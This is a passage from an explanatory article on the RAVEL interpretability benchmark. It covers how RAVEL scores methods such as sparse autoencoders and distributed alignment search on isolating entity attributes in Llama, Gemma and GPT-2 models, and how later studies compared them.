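# The RAVEL benchmark for separating entity attributes inside language models

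## What RAVEL measures and how the test is built

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) is a benchmark for interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent. It tests whether a method can find the part of a model's internal state that holds one fact about a thing, such as the continent a city is in, and change that fact without changing others, such as the city's language. Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *RAVEL* (2024), along with a first comparison of methods on the language model Llama 2 7B.

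The problem behind RAVEL is that a single neuron, meaning one position in the lists of numbers a network computes with, can help represent several concepts. A method meant to find the neurons for "continent" may find a set that represents continent, country and language together. Those neurons would still predict the continent, and altering them would still alter it, so neither result shows that they represent the continent alone. A test must also check what happens to the country and the language when those neurons change. Several groups had proposed methods for separating such concepts before 2024, but Huang and colleagues found that nobody had benchmarked them.

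The RAVEL paper sets four requirements for an interpretability method. It should be faithful, meaning it describes the model accurately. It should be causal, tracing how the model's components affect the output. Its findings should generalize to similar inputs that the model also gets right. And it should isolate individual concepts. The benchmark's name and most of its design come from this last requirement.

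### Swapping one feature

In RAVEL, Paris is an entity, country is one of its attributes, and France is the value of that attribute. Llama 2 is a transformer, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. The running vector is called the token's residual stream, and the model might keep a value such as France there. In Llama 2 7B, the vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

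Huang and colleagues looked for attributes only in the residual stream, because every layer's contribution passes through it, and only at the last token of the entity's name, where information about the whole name probably collects. Llama 2 splits "Paris" into pieces, for example, so they used the last piece, "is". The model processes text from left to right, so in "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" cannot depend on the words that follow. The model therefore has to use the same vector whether the question is about the continent or the language.

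A featurizer is a function that rewrites this vector in new coordinates. It may be a rotation or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that learns without labels to rebuild the vector from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In RAVEL, a feature is the set of new coordinates that a method identifies as encoding one attribute.

An invented example shows why the choice of coordinates matters. Let *c* stand for continent (+1 for Europe, −1 for Asia) and *l* for language (+1 for French, −1 for Japanese), and suppose a model stores them in two neurons as n₁ = c + l and n₂ = c − l. Paris is then (2, 0) and Tokyo is (−2, 0). Copying Tokyo's n₁ into Paris changes both facts, and copying n₂ changes neither, so no choice of neurons isolates the continent. The coordinates (n₁ + n₂)/2 and (n₁ − n₂)/2, which rotate the axes by 45 degrees and rescale them, recover *c* and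 *l* separately. Copying only the first coordinate from Tokyo into Paris gives neuron values of (0, −2), which represent an Asian city where people speak French.

RAVEL tests a feature by an operation of this kind, the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It needs two prompts. The base prompt is the one the model answers, and the source prompt supplies the values to copy. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, a test of a "continent" feature runs as follows:

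1. The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and records the residual stream at the last token of "Tokyo" in some chosen layer.
2. The model then processes the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", as far as the same layer, and the experimenter takes the vector at the last token of "Paris".
3. The featurizer converts both vectors, and Tokyo's values overwrite those of Paris in the "continent" coordinates. All other coordinates keep the values they had for Paris.
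4. The inverse of the featurizer turns the mixed result back into an ordinary vector, and the model completes its run from there.

If the output changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature encodes the continent, at least for this pair. The experimenter then makes the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The output should still be "French". If it is "Japanese", the feature also encodes language.

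For methods that pick out a linear subspace, steps 3 and 4 reduce to one line. Let the rows of a matrix W be the *k* mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the feature. The new vector is then

h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

The second term is the source's component inside the subspace, and the first is everything in the base outside it.

The benchmark is causal because this operation changes an internal state and records the effect on the output. An interchange intervention copies the feature's value from a second prompt instead of adding noise or writing in a constant, because most conceivable interventions would set the feature to a value that no input ever produces. The model does reach the copied value on real text, although, as the invented example shows, the combination of copied and unchanged coordinates may be one that no real city produces.

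Step 4 uses the featurizer's inverse. A rotation can be inverted exactly, up to rounding, but a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector only approximately. Huang and colleagues warn that a larger reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the model under study.

### Entities, prompts and splits

The dataset covers five types of entity. For each model studied, the experimenters kept only the entities and prompts that the model handles well. The last two columns show the result for Llama 2 7B.

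| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Entities kept for Llama 2 7B | Accuracy on the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 | 800 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 | 94.3% |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 | 600 | 95.1% |
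| Physical object | Biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 | 96.4% |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* also gives 3,552 cities but lists 4,137 rows across the release's three city files. The extra rows may be there because cities with the same name are listed separately. An ID column tells them apart.

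Huang and colleagues chose attributes that depend on one another in different ways. A city's country entails its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone makes the country easy to guess without strictly implying it. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either of those pairs, but their values come from the same pool of numbers, so a feature that encoded only "the number to print next" would confuse them. After Tokyo's country feature replaces that of Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan when the prompt asks for the country, but still in Europe when it asks for the continent. These two answers contradict each other, and Huang and colleagues accept that some pairs of attributes may not be fully separable inside a given model.

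RAVEL uses two kinds of prompts. An attribute prompt mentions the entity and stops where the value of an attribute should come next. It can be a plain sentence or formatted like a data file, such as a record that gives the city and ends after the word "continent". Some attribute prompts start with a worked example ("Toronto is in Canada"). An entity prompt is a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the entity but doesn't call for any of its attributes. Base prompts are always attribute prompts, because the test scores the model's answer to them, but source prompts can be either kind.

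In a sample record from the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* page, the base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the source prompt is the Wikipedia fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". If the method is targeting the country, the correct output after the swap is "Canada"; if it is targeting anything else, the correct output is still "Japan". The fragment's next word, "Island", isn't used in scoring, but it shows that the sentence is about Vancouver Island, not the city. Sampling from Wikipedia will produce some mismatches like this. Later papers often call the source prompt the "counterfactual" prompt. One of them, *HyperDAS* (2025), presents a method for automating the search for features and illustrates RAVEL with a base prompt about Albert Einstein's field and a source sentence about Marie Curie.

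RAVEL splits its data in two ways to test whether findings generalize. The Entity split puts half of the entities in training, a quarter in development and a quarter in the final test, and uses the same prompt templates throughout. A method must therefore work on entities, such as cities, that were not in its training data. The Context split uses the same entities throughout and divides the templates in the same proportions, so it tests whether a method works on new wording.

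For some attributes, the Entity split is much harder than the Context split. In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read each attribute off the residual stream. For laureates' birth years, the classifier was right essentially every time on new prompts about laureates seen in training, but only 1% of the time on other laureates. Good results on the Context split alone could therefore come from memorizing the entities.

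To filter the data for Llama 2 7B, the researchers kept the entities on which the model was most accurate across all templates, and the templates on which it was most accurate across all entities. They accepted a latitude or longitude within two degrees of the true one, and checked by hand whether open-ended answers, such as the duties of an occupation, made sense. They filtered the data because they wanted to study why models succeed, and to avoid complications from methods that behave differently on facts the model gets wrong. The filter kept 800 of 3,552 cities, and a score therefore describes only the entities the model knows best. The filter must also be rerun for each new model, so test sets generally differ between models.

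### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Write II(F, x, x′) for the model's output on base prompt x after feature F takes its value from source prompt x′. Let E be the base entity, E′ the source entity, and A(E) the correct value of attribute A for E. If a method proposes feature F for attribute A, the scores are:

Cause(A) = the share of pairs for which II(F, x, x′) = A(E′), where x asks about A

Iso(A) = the share of pairs for which II(F, x, x′) = B(E), where x asks about another attribute B, averaged over all such B

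Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

A feature scores well on Cause when it changes its own attribute to the source entity's value, and on Iso, which measures isolation, when it leaves the other attributes unchanged. The result for an entity type is the mean Disentangle score over its attributes, and a method's overall result is the mean over the five types.

Because Iso is an average, it can understate a serious failure. If a "country" feature always changes both the country and the language but never changes the other four city attributes, its Cause score is 1 and its Iso score is 4/5. It therefore gets a Disentangle score of 0.9, although it has not separated country from language at all. The scores for particular pairs of attributes therefore matter as well as the total.

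RAVEL does not score faithfulness separately. Huang and colleagues reason that a method must follow the model's underlying structure to succeed on the test, so they favor whichever method separates attributes more. It is disputed whether this assumption holds for methods that learn their features from intervention results.

### Why doing nothing scores one half

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores, so an intervention that changes nothing and one that changes every attribute both score 0.5. The first never produces the source entity's value, so its Cause score is 0, but it leaves the other attributes alone, so its Iso score is 1. The second, which might replace all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's, changes every target attribute, so its Cause score is 1, but it also changes every other attribute, so its Iso score is 0.

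An intervention that transfers all of the attributes together on a fraction p of the pairs, and none of them on the rest, also averages 0.5 for any p, because Cause is p and Iso is 1 − p. A higher score requires some selectivity, while a lower one means that either the wrong attributes moved or the model's answers began to match neither city. The useful range is therefore 0.5 to 1, and a method that scores 0.6 has covered a fifth of it.

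Actual scores are somewhat lower than these ideals. The model is right on 94 to 97% of the filtered prompts, so doing nothing gives an Iso score of about 0.94 to 0.97 and a total just under one half. Copying the entire vector, which Huang and colleagues included as a baseline, scored lower still, at 40.5% on the Entity split and 39.5% on the Context split. Copying one vector at one token evidently does not transfer all of a city's attributes, which fits their caution that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

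Pairs of entities that share a value raise the reference points. If the base is Paris and the source is Rome, the correct answer after a continent swap is still "Europe", so an intervention that does nothing is scored as correct. If s is the share of pairs with the same value for the target attribute, doing nothing scores s on Cause and 1 on Iso, for an average of (1 + s)/2. A perfect swap of everything likewise scores higher on Iso when the two entities have the same value for one of the other attributes. For random pairs, s is at least one divided by the number of possible values. Doing nothing therefore scores at least 0.58 with six continents and at least 0.75 with two textures, hard and soft.

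The formulas in the RAVEL paper don't exclude pairs of entities that share the same value for the attribute being tested, but its detailed results imply that the Cause score leaves them out. The size of a physical object has only four values (millimeters, centimeters, meters, kilometers), so at least a quarter of random pairs would agree. One method's "size" feature left the other attributes intact 98% of the time, and so did almost nothing, but its Cause score was 2% rather than the roughly 25% expected if agreeing pairs were included. The results don't indicate whether the Iso score also leaves out pairs that agree on the other attributes, such as two cities in different countries, which may well share a continent.

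Shared values seem to affect a later version of the test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, reuses RAVEL's continent, country and language questions and reports a single accuracy over a test set in which half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute. Doing nothing should again score (1 + s)/2. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) measured something close to this baseline by swapping a randomly chosen subspace in Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over layers, this scored 61% for continent, 55% for language and 50% for country. By the formula, these scores imply that about 22% of pairs share a continent, 10% a language and almost none a country. The percentages are rough because a random swap is not quite the same as doing nothing, but their order is what geography would predict. A score of 60% on this version of the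 test is therefore no better than chance for continent but ten points above chance for country.

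## The first comparison of methods, on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested seven methods this way in 2024. All seven use the vector at the last token of the entity's name, and each produces a set of coordinates to swap. The methods differ in how they find those coordinates and in what information they use: unlabelled vectors, the correct attribute values, or the model's own answers after a swap.

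### Features learned without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first new coordinate captures as much as possible of the variation among the training vectors, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. PCA doesn't identify which coordinates encode the continent, so Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and drives most of them to zero. The "continent" feature is the set of coordinates whose weights stay above a threshold.

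PCA does not tie a direction of large variation to a single attribute. At every feature size, the coordinates the classifier selected overlapped heavily with the first principal components, so the features for different attributes probably shared many coordinates. For most attributes, the largest feature tested scored best.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns without labels. It expands the model's 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features and then rebuilds the original vector from them:

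f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The original vector is h, the list of features is f, and the reconstruction is ĥ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on f, which keeps most features at zero for any one input. An L1-penalized classifier then selects the features for each attribute, as it did for PCA.

Two details limit how far this SAE's results apply to other SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, each mentioning an entity from the training set. If each sentence supplied one vector, the SAE had about six training examples per feature. It also reconstructs the model's state imperfectly, so using it would alter that state even if no features were swapped. Later tests used other autoencoders.

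### A subspace learned from attribute values

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses the correct attribute values from the start. It comes from work on removing information from vectors. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, wanted to delete a concept such as gender from a model's representations while changing as little else as possible. They set up a contest between a linear classifier θ, which learns to predict the concept, and a projection, which removes *k* directions from the vector to make that prediction as poor as possible. In RAVEL's terms, the contest is

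min over θ, max over W, of Σ CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, A(E))

where the rows of W are the *k* directions and CE is cross-entropy, a measure of error that falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct value. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the projection. The contest is useful because a concept often leaves traces in several directions. Removing the one direction that a single classifier relies on may leave enough for another classifier to succeed.

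Ravfogel and colleagues delete the subspace they find, whereas Huang and colleagues treat it as the feature and swap it between entities. The reasoning is that if no linear classifier can recover a city's country once these directions are removed, the directions must contain the country. This doesn't show that the model uses them, because such classifiers measure a correlation between the vector and the attribute, and RLAP never runs the rest of the model to see how a swap affects the answer.

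### Features learned from the model's answers

The other four methods do run the model during training. They perform interchange interventions and adjust the feature until the model gives the right answers, while its weights stay fixed.

Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the original neurons and learns which of them to swap:

h_new = (1 − m) ⊙ h_base + m ⊙ h_source

The mask m has an entry of 0 or 1 for every neuron, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice, so training starts with values between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes them toward 0 or 1. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues used an early version of this method in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021). They studied an LSTM, an older type of language model, and learned both a mask over its 1,300 hidden units and the values to write into the chosen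 ones. Changing about five units switched the model's preference between a singular and a plural verb in 88.8% of cases. RAVEL's version takes the new values from the source prompt instead of learning them.

A mask fails when every relevant neuron mixes two attributes, as in the invented example of continent and language. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a subspace, which can lie at any angle to the neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs and whose weights rotate those inputs by 20 degrees. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input's value should turn the answer from false to true. Copying the first neuron raises the output from −1.2 to only −0.26, and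 it must exceed zero to count as true. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back raises the output to 0.08, which gives the correct answer.

In a large model nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS searches for it by gradient descent. In RAVEL, the search adjusts only W, the matrix that defines the subspace to swap, and the loss for an attribute A is

L_Cause(A) = CE(II(F, x, x′), A(E′))

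This loss is low when the model, asked about A after the swap, gives a high probability to the source entity's value. Geiger and colleagues had already found that allowing rotation can matter a great deal. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. Swapping subspaces found by DAS changed the network's answer as a hypothesized algorithm predicted in up to 100% of cases, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search.

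DBM and DAS both have the same gap: nothing in L_Cause discourages a feature that carries other attributes along. A "country" feature that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect would get a perfect loss. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term, which gives the multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS:

L(A) = L_Cause(A) + the average over every other attribute B of CE(II(F, x_B, x′), B(E))

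Here x_B is a base prompt that asks about B.

Earlier work on masks used similar ideas. De Cao and colleagues penalized changes to the model's other predictions, and *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) combined several interventions, each with its own intended effect, into one training objective. In RAVEL, the added term is a smooth version of the Iso score, just as L_Cause is a smooth version of the Cause score. This gives MDBM and MDAS an advantage over the other methods, because they train on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures, although on different entities or prompts.

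### The scores

Huang and colleagues tried all 32 layers and settled on layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other four entity types. They chose each method's settings on the development data and then ran the test once. The table gives the mean Disentangle score over the five entity types, in percent.

| Method | What it swaps | What it learns from | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
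| Full swap | The whole vector | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Principal components | Unlabelled vectors, then attribute values to pick components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Sparse features | Unlabelled vectors, then attribute values to pick features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | A subspace | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Neurons | Answers about the target attribute after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
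| MDBM | Neurons | Answers about all attributes after a swap | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | A subspace | Answers about the target attribute after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | A subspace | Answers about all attributes after a swap | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Methods with more supervision mostly score higher, which Huang and colleagues call unsurprising. Subspaces also do better than neurons under the same training signal. On the Entity split, DAS beats DBM by 4.3 points and MDAS beats MDBM by 6.4. The difference between the SAE and RLAP on that split is probably too small to mean anything, given a single test run.

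The scores look less impressive when compared with the roughly 48% that an intervention should score by doing nothing. Huang and colleagues don't make this comparison. On the Entity split, the SAE and RLAP score close to this baseline, and PCA scores well below it. MDAS gets about a fifth of the way from 50% to 100% on the Entity split, and just under a third of the way on the Context split.

Huang and colleagues varied feature size from about 1% of the vector's dimensions to about half, and larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. For DAS and MDAS they tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions. MDAS already scored well at around 4% of the vector, but for most attributes one of the two largest sizes did best. No method in the comparison requires the features of different attributes to occupy separate parts of the vector, and the test checks only each feature's effects.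 At the largest size, three subspaces could not all be perpendicular, because the vector has only 4,096 dimensions.

### What the averages hide

Methods with similar Entity scores can differ greatly in the two components of that score, Iso and Cause. Each cell gives Iso first and Cause second.

| Entity type | SAE | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 81.9 / 23.7 | 51.3 / 73.0 | 89.8 / 57.1 |
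| Nobel laureate | 62.9 / 33.6 | 74.3 / 36.6 | 87.6 / 34.0 |
| Verb | 52.1 / 44.0 | 51.3 / 52.3 | 90.2 / 8.8 |
| Physical object | 79.6 / 25.8 | 84.0 / 38.1 | 88.0 / 33.9 |
| Occupation | 63.0 / 19.1 | 64.9 / 38.7 | 83.4 / 28.5 |

For cities, DAS is better than MDAS at changing the target attribute, but it disturbs the others about half the time. The SAE's features mostly leave the other attributes alone, but they fail to change the target in three cases out of four. The features the classifier picked apparently didn't carry enough of the attribute. The SAE's Iso of 81.9% suggests that poor reconstruction was not the main problem, since a badly rebuilt vector would have disturbed the other attributes too.

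A city's country shows what the extra loss term in MDAS achieves. The DAS "country" feature has a Cause score of 83.8 and an Iso score of 30.1, for a Disentangle score of 57.0. With MDAS, Cause falls to 65.6 and Iso rises to 82.7:

½ (65.6 + 82.7) = 74.15

So after the swap, about 66 of 100 answers about the country name the source city's country, and about 83 of 100 answers about other attributes are still right for the base city. The model would have made about three of the 17 errors without any intervention, so the swap caused roughly 14. Iso is an average over five other attributes, and these errors may be spread evenly or fall mainly on one of them, such as language.

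Cities also account for more than half of MDAS's overall lead over DAS on the Entity split. MDAS beats DAS there by 11.3 points for cities, 5.3 for laureates and 4.2 for occupations. The two are about level on physical objects (60.9 for MDAS, 61.1 for DAS), and MDAS is behind on verbs (49.5 against 51.8). On the Context split, the largest gain is for laureates, where MDAS scores 69.2 and DAS 46.5.

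The methods fail most clearly on verbs. When the test verbs are new, the MDAS features change the target attribute only 8.8% of the time, and only 1.2% of the time for the past tense. They change almost nothing, which gives them an Iso score of 90.2 and a total close to 50. DAS reaches a similar total on the past tense by replacing nearly everything about the verb. Its feature transfers the source verb's past tense 92.0% of the time but leaves the other attributes intact only 11.9% of the time. The SAE shows both patterns on verbs. Its "definition" feature has a Cause score of 3.5 and its "past tense" feature has one of 87.3, but both have totals near 50.

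The model may have no separate past-tense feature. A verb's past tense, third-person form and pronunciation all follow closely from which verb it is, so a model could store the verb's identity and compute each of these when a prompt requires it. The dataset makes the problem harder because each of its 986 verbs has its own value for every attribute. In the side experiment with linear classifiers, accuracy on the past tense was 100% for familiar verbs and zero for new ones. A classifier cannot predict a past tense that was not among its training labels, so the zero does not show that the model lacks the information. MDAS did only somewhat better on familiar verbs in new prompts, where its Cause score rose to 26.8.

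### Which attributes separate, and at which layers

Huang and colleagues swapped the feature for each city attribute and measured how often every attribute took the source city's value, to see which attributes change together. Under DAS, swapping any attribute's feature also tends to change the continent and the time zone. For instance, swapping the "continent" feature changes the time zone 62% of the time. Some of this overlap occurs because many time zones in the dataset begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

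MDAS removes most of these side effects, but it still has difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair tends to change the other. All five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS) have difficulty with these pairs, although their training objectives differ. Language and continent, however, can be separated.

The two pairs of attributes that are hard to separate are related in different ways. A country and its main language usually occur together, so text about one often predicts the other, while latitude and longitude mainly share a range of possible numbers. The remaining overlap between latitude and longitude is limited. The MDAS "latitude" feature has an Iso score of 91.4, so even if every error fell on longitude, swapping the feature would make at most 43% of the longitude answers wrong. All five methods show the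 same pattern, which makes it less likely to come from a quirk of one training objective. However, they all look for neurons or linear subspaces in the same vector, so they could all miss the same structure. What such pairs imply about the model's organization is disputed.

How well attributes can be separated also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues followed the MDAS "country" feature through the layers, testing it on cities that were not in the training data. In the early layers its Cause score is low, because what MDAS learns from the training cities doesn't carry over to new ones. Cause is fairly high from layer 8, but Iso is only about 0.5 there. Iso then climbs to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually disentangles an entity's attributes as it processes the name. Their layer-by-layer curve covers one attribute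 and one method, so the conclusion is firmer for country than for attributes in general. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applied MDAS to the language attribute in the newer Llama-3.1-8B and also found that a middle layer, layer 14, worked best.

Huang and colleagues name two limits of their comparison. First, they tested only one model, and another architecture or training procedure might favor other methods, so they advise researchers to rebuild the benchmark for each new model. Second, they intervened at only one token, while a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. The birth years of Nobel laureates may be an example. For laureates outside the training data, no method transferred the birth year more than 2.3% of the time, not even PCA, whose feature disrupted the other attributes in about 70% of cases. The year may not be available at the last token of the name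 in layer 7, in which case no choice of coordinates there could transfer it.

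## Later tests of sparse autoencoders, and of the score itself

The SAE in the 2024 comparison scored about as well as doing nothing. The cause could be SAEs as a method, or the small training set and the linear classifier that Huang and colleagues used to pick features. Later studies instead tested SAEs trained on large, general collections of text and picked features with DBM, which gave SAE features the same supervision as neurons.

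### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether SAE features can separate a city's country from its continent. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, performs poorly on geography questions, so they put five worked examples before each question. They kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and for which the model answered correctly. Pairing every city with itself and every other city gave 1,600 swaps for each attribute. They divided the swaps at random between training and testing, so the test cities also appeared in training. They chose this split, which is easier than RAVEL's Entity split, to give the SAEs their best chance.

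The table gives Disentangle scores, in percent, for swaps in two of the layers.

| Features | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 54, 59 | 52, 57 | 44, 44 | 40, 39 |

The DAS scores show that GPT-2 small has linear subspaces that separate the two facts, so an SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could have scored equally well, but the best of the four SAEs only matched the neurons.

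The neurons may not have separated country from continent at all. In layer 1, the mask for "country" swapped 89% of the neurons. The country changed correctly 96% of the time, but the continent stayed correct only 46% of the time. The mask for "continent" swapped 12% of the neurons, left the country correct 97% of the time and produced the right continent 48% of the time. Swapping every neuron for "country" and none for "continent" would give almost the same numbers if a little under half of the pairs share a continent, which is plausible for 40 cities common enough in English text to have single-token names. The OpenAI SAE's results split in nearly the same way, so its 73% may also be close to the score for no separation.

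Chaudhary and Geiger also ran GPT-2 on each SAE's reconstruction of the vector without swapping anything. In layer 1, the model still answered 95% of the questions correctly with the OpenAI SAE, but only about half with the Bloom SAE. Some of the Bloom SAE's low score therefore comes from reconstruction error, regardless of what its features represent. With one of the Apollo SAEs, accuracy fell to 1% or less. This is hard to reconcile with the model's 86% accuracy on country answers after a swap with the same SAE, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

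### SAEBench: comparing SAEs with each other

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests of SAE quality, one adapted from RAVEL, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their version of RAVEL covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It omits some of the hardest cases in the original, such as laureates' birth years and separating latitude from longitude. They kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. For each SAE, they trained an MDBM mask on 7,000 examples, half requiring a change and half requiring none, and tested it on 3,000 others.

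An experimenter who swaps SAE features must also decide whether to add back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, where h is the base vector and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Adding the error back after the swap preserves the part of h that the SAE failed to capture. Karvonen and colleagues do this in other tests but not in RAVEL, because it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. It also lowered the Cause score, perhaps because the error still contains some of the base city's identity, which swapping features can't replace.

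As an upper reference point, they trained MDAS and an MDBM mask together, which scored 0.87. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test on an SAE with about 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and it scored 0.71.

Among SAEs with the usual 40 to 200 active features per token, the Matryoshka design did best on RAVEL. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the vector several times, first from a short list of features and then from longer lists that include those features, which encourages the earliest features to stay general. Karvonen and colleagues also found that RAVEL scores tended to rise with the number of active features, even past 400. They suggest that strong pressure toward sparsity makes each active feature combine several concepts.

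One form of this problem, feature absorption, applies directly to the country and continent attributes. A city in India is always in Asia, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature by letting its "India" feature also carry the information about Asia, and learning a second feature for "Asia, except India". Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. But swapping the "India" feature would then change the continent along with the country, which RAVEL penalizes.

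### MIB: comparing SAEs with neurons on larger models

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another. Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL's city questions in MIB to compare SAEs with other kinds of features. They use a small causal model as a hypothesis about how the language model answers. It has one variable each for the city's country, continent and language, and another for the attribute that the prompt asks about. It outputs the value of that attribute. A method scores a point whenever the language model's answer after a swap matches the causal model's.

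DAS and DBM here correspond to MDAS and MDBM, because the training data include both swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama models, and Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error back. The scores below are percentages for the best layer.

| Features | Gemma 2 2B: continent | country | language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | country | language |
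|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

On Gemma, the SAE's features match neurons for continent and language but score nine points lower for country, where they do no better than swapping the whole vector. On Llama, they score two to eight points lower than neurons on all three attributes. DAS scores highest for every attribute on both models, though it beats neurons by only two points for country on Gemma.

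Some of these scores are close to chance. Muratore and Mathis swapped random subspaces as a baseline, and on Gemma the SAE beats that baseline by only eleven points for continent, six for country and four for language. Some of that margin comes from reporting the best layer.

These results make it unlikely that the 2024 finding was due only to a poor SAE or a poor way of selecting features. Even with professionally trained SAEs and masks learned from the model's answers, SAE features do no better than neurons on this task, and sometimes do worse. However, the comparison leaves out the Matryoshka design, so a better SAE might still outperform neurons.

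### Why the scores don't line up across papers

The rise in SAE scores from 49% in 2024 to 71% in SAEBench may not mean that SAEs improved, because the scores of the supervised subspace methods moved by even more, though those methods changed much less.

| Study | Model | Attributes to separate | Score of the supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 23, over five entity types | 60–66% |
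| Chaudhary and Geiger | GPT-2 small | 2, for 40 cities | 94–96% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 6, for cities and laureates | 87% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 3, for cities | 64–85% |

Most of that spread probably comes from differences between the tests. Each study chose its own entities, attributes and split between training and test data, so even the score for doing nothing differs between them. SAEBench and MIB also treat reconstruction error differently, even though both test Gemma Scope SAEs on the same model. Only comparisons within one study, on the same data, show which features separate attributes better.

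### SAEs with random parts

Even within one study, a high score is good evidence about an SAE only if an SAE that had learned much less would score lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with part of the network kept at or near its random starting values.

An SAE has two halves: an encoder that computes the features' values, and a decoder that gives each feature a direction and rebuilds the vector from them. The researchers restricted one half or the other:

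- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns to make use of it.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may turn during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. It can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

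They trained each version on 500 million tokens of web text, with 32 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and scored it on SAEBench's version of RAVEL. The table gives the Disentangle scores for BatchTopK, a common SAE design, set to about 160 active features per token. Where they tried two kinds of random start, it gives the better score.

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
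|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

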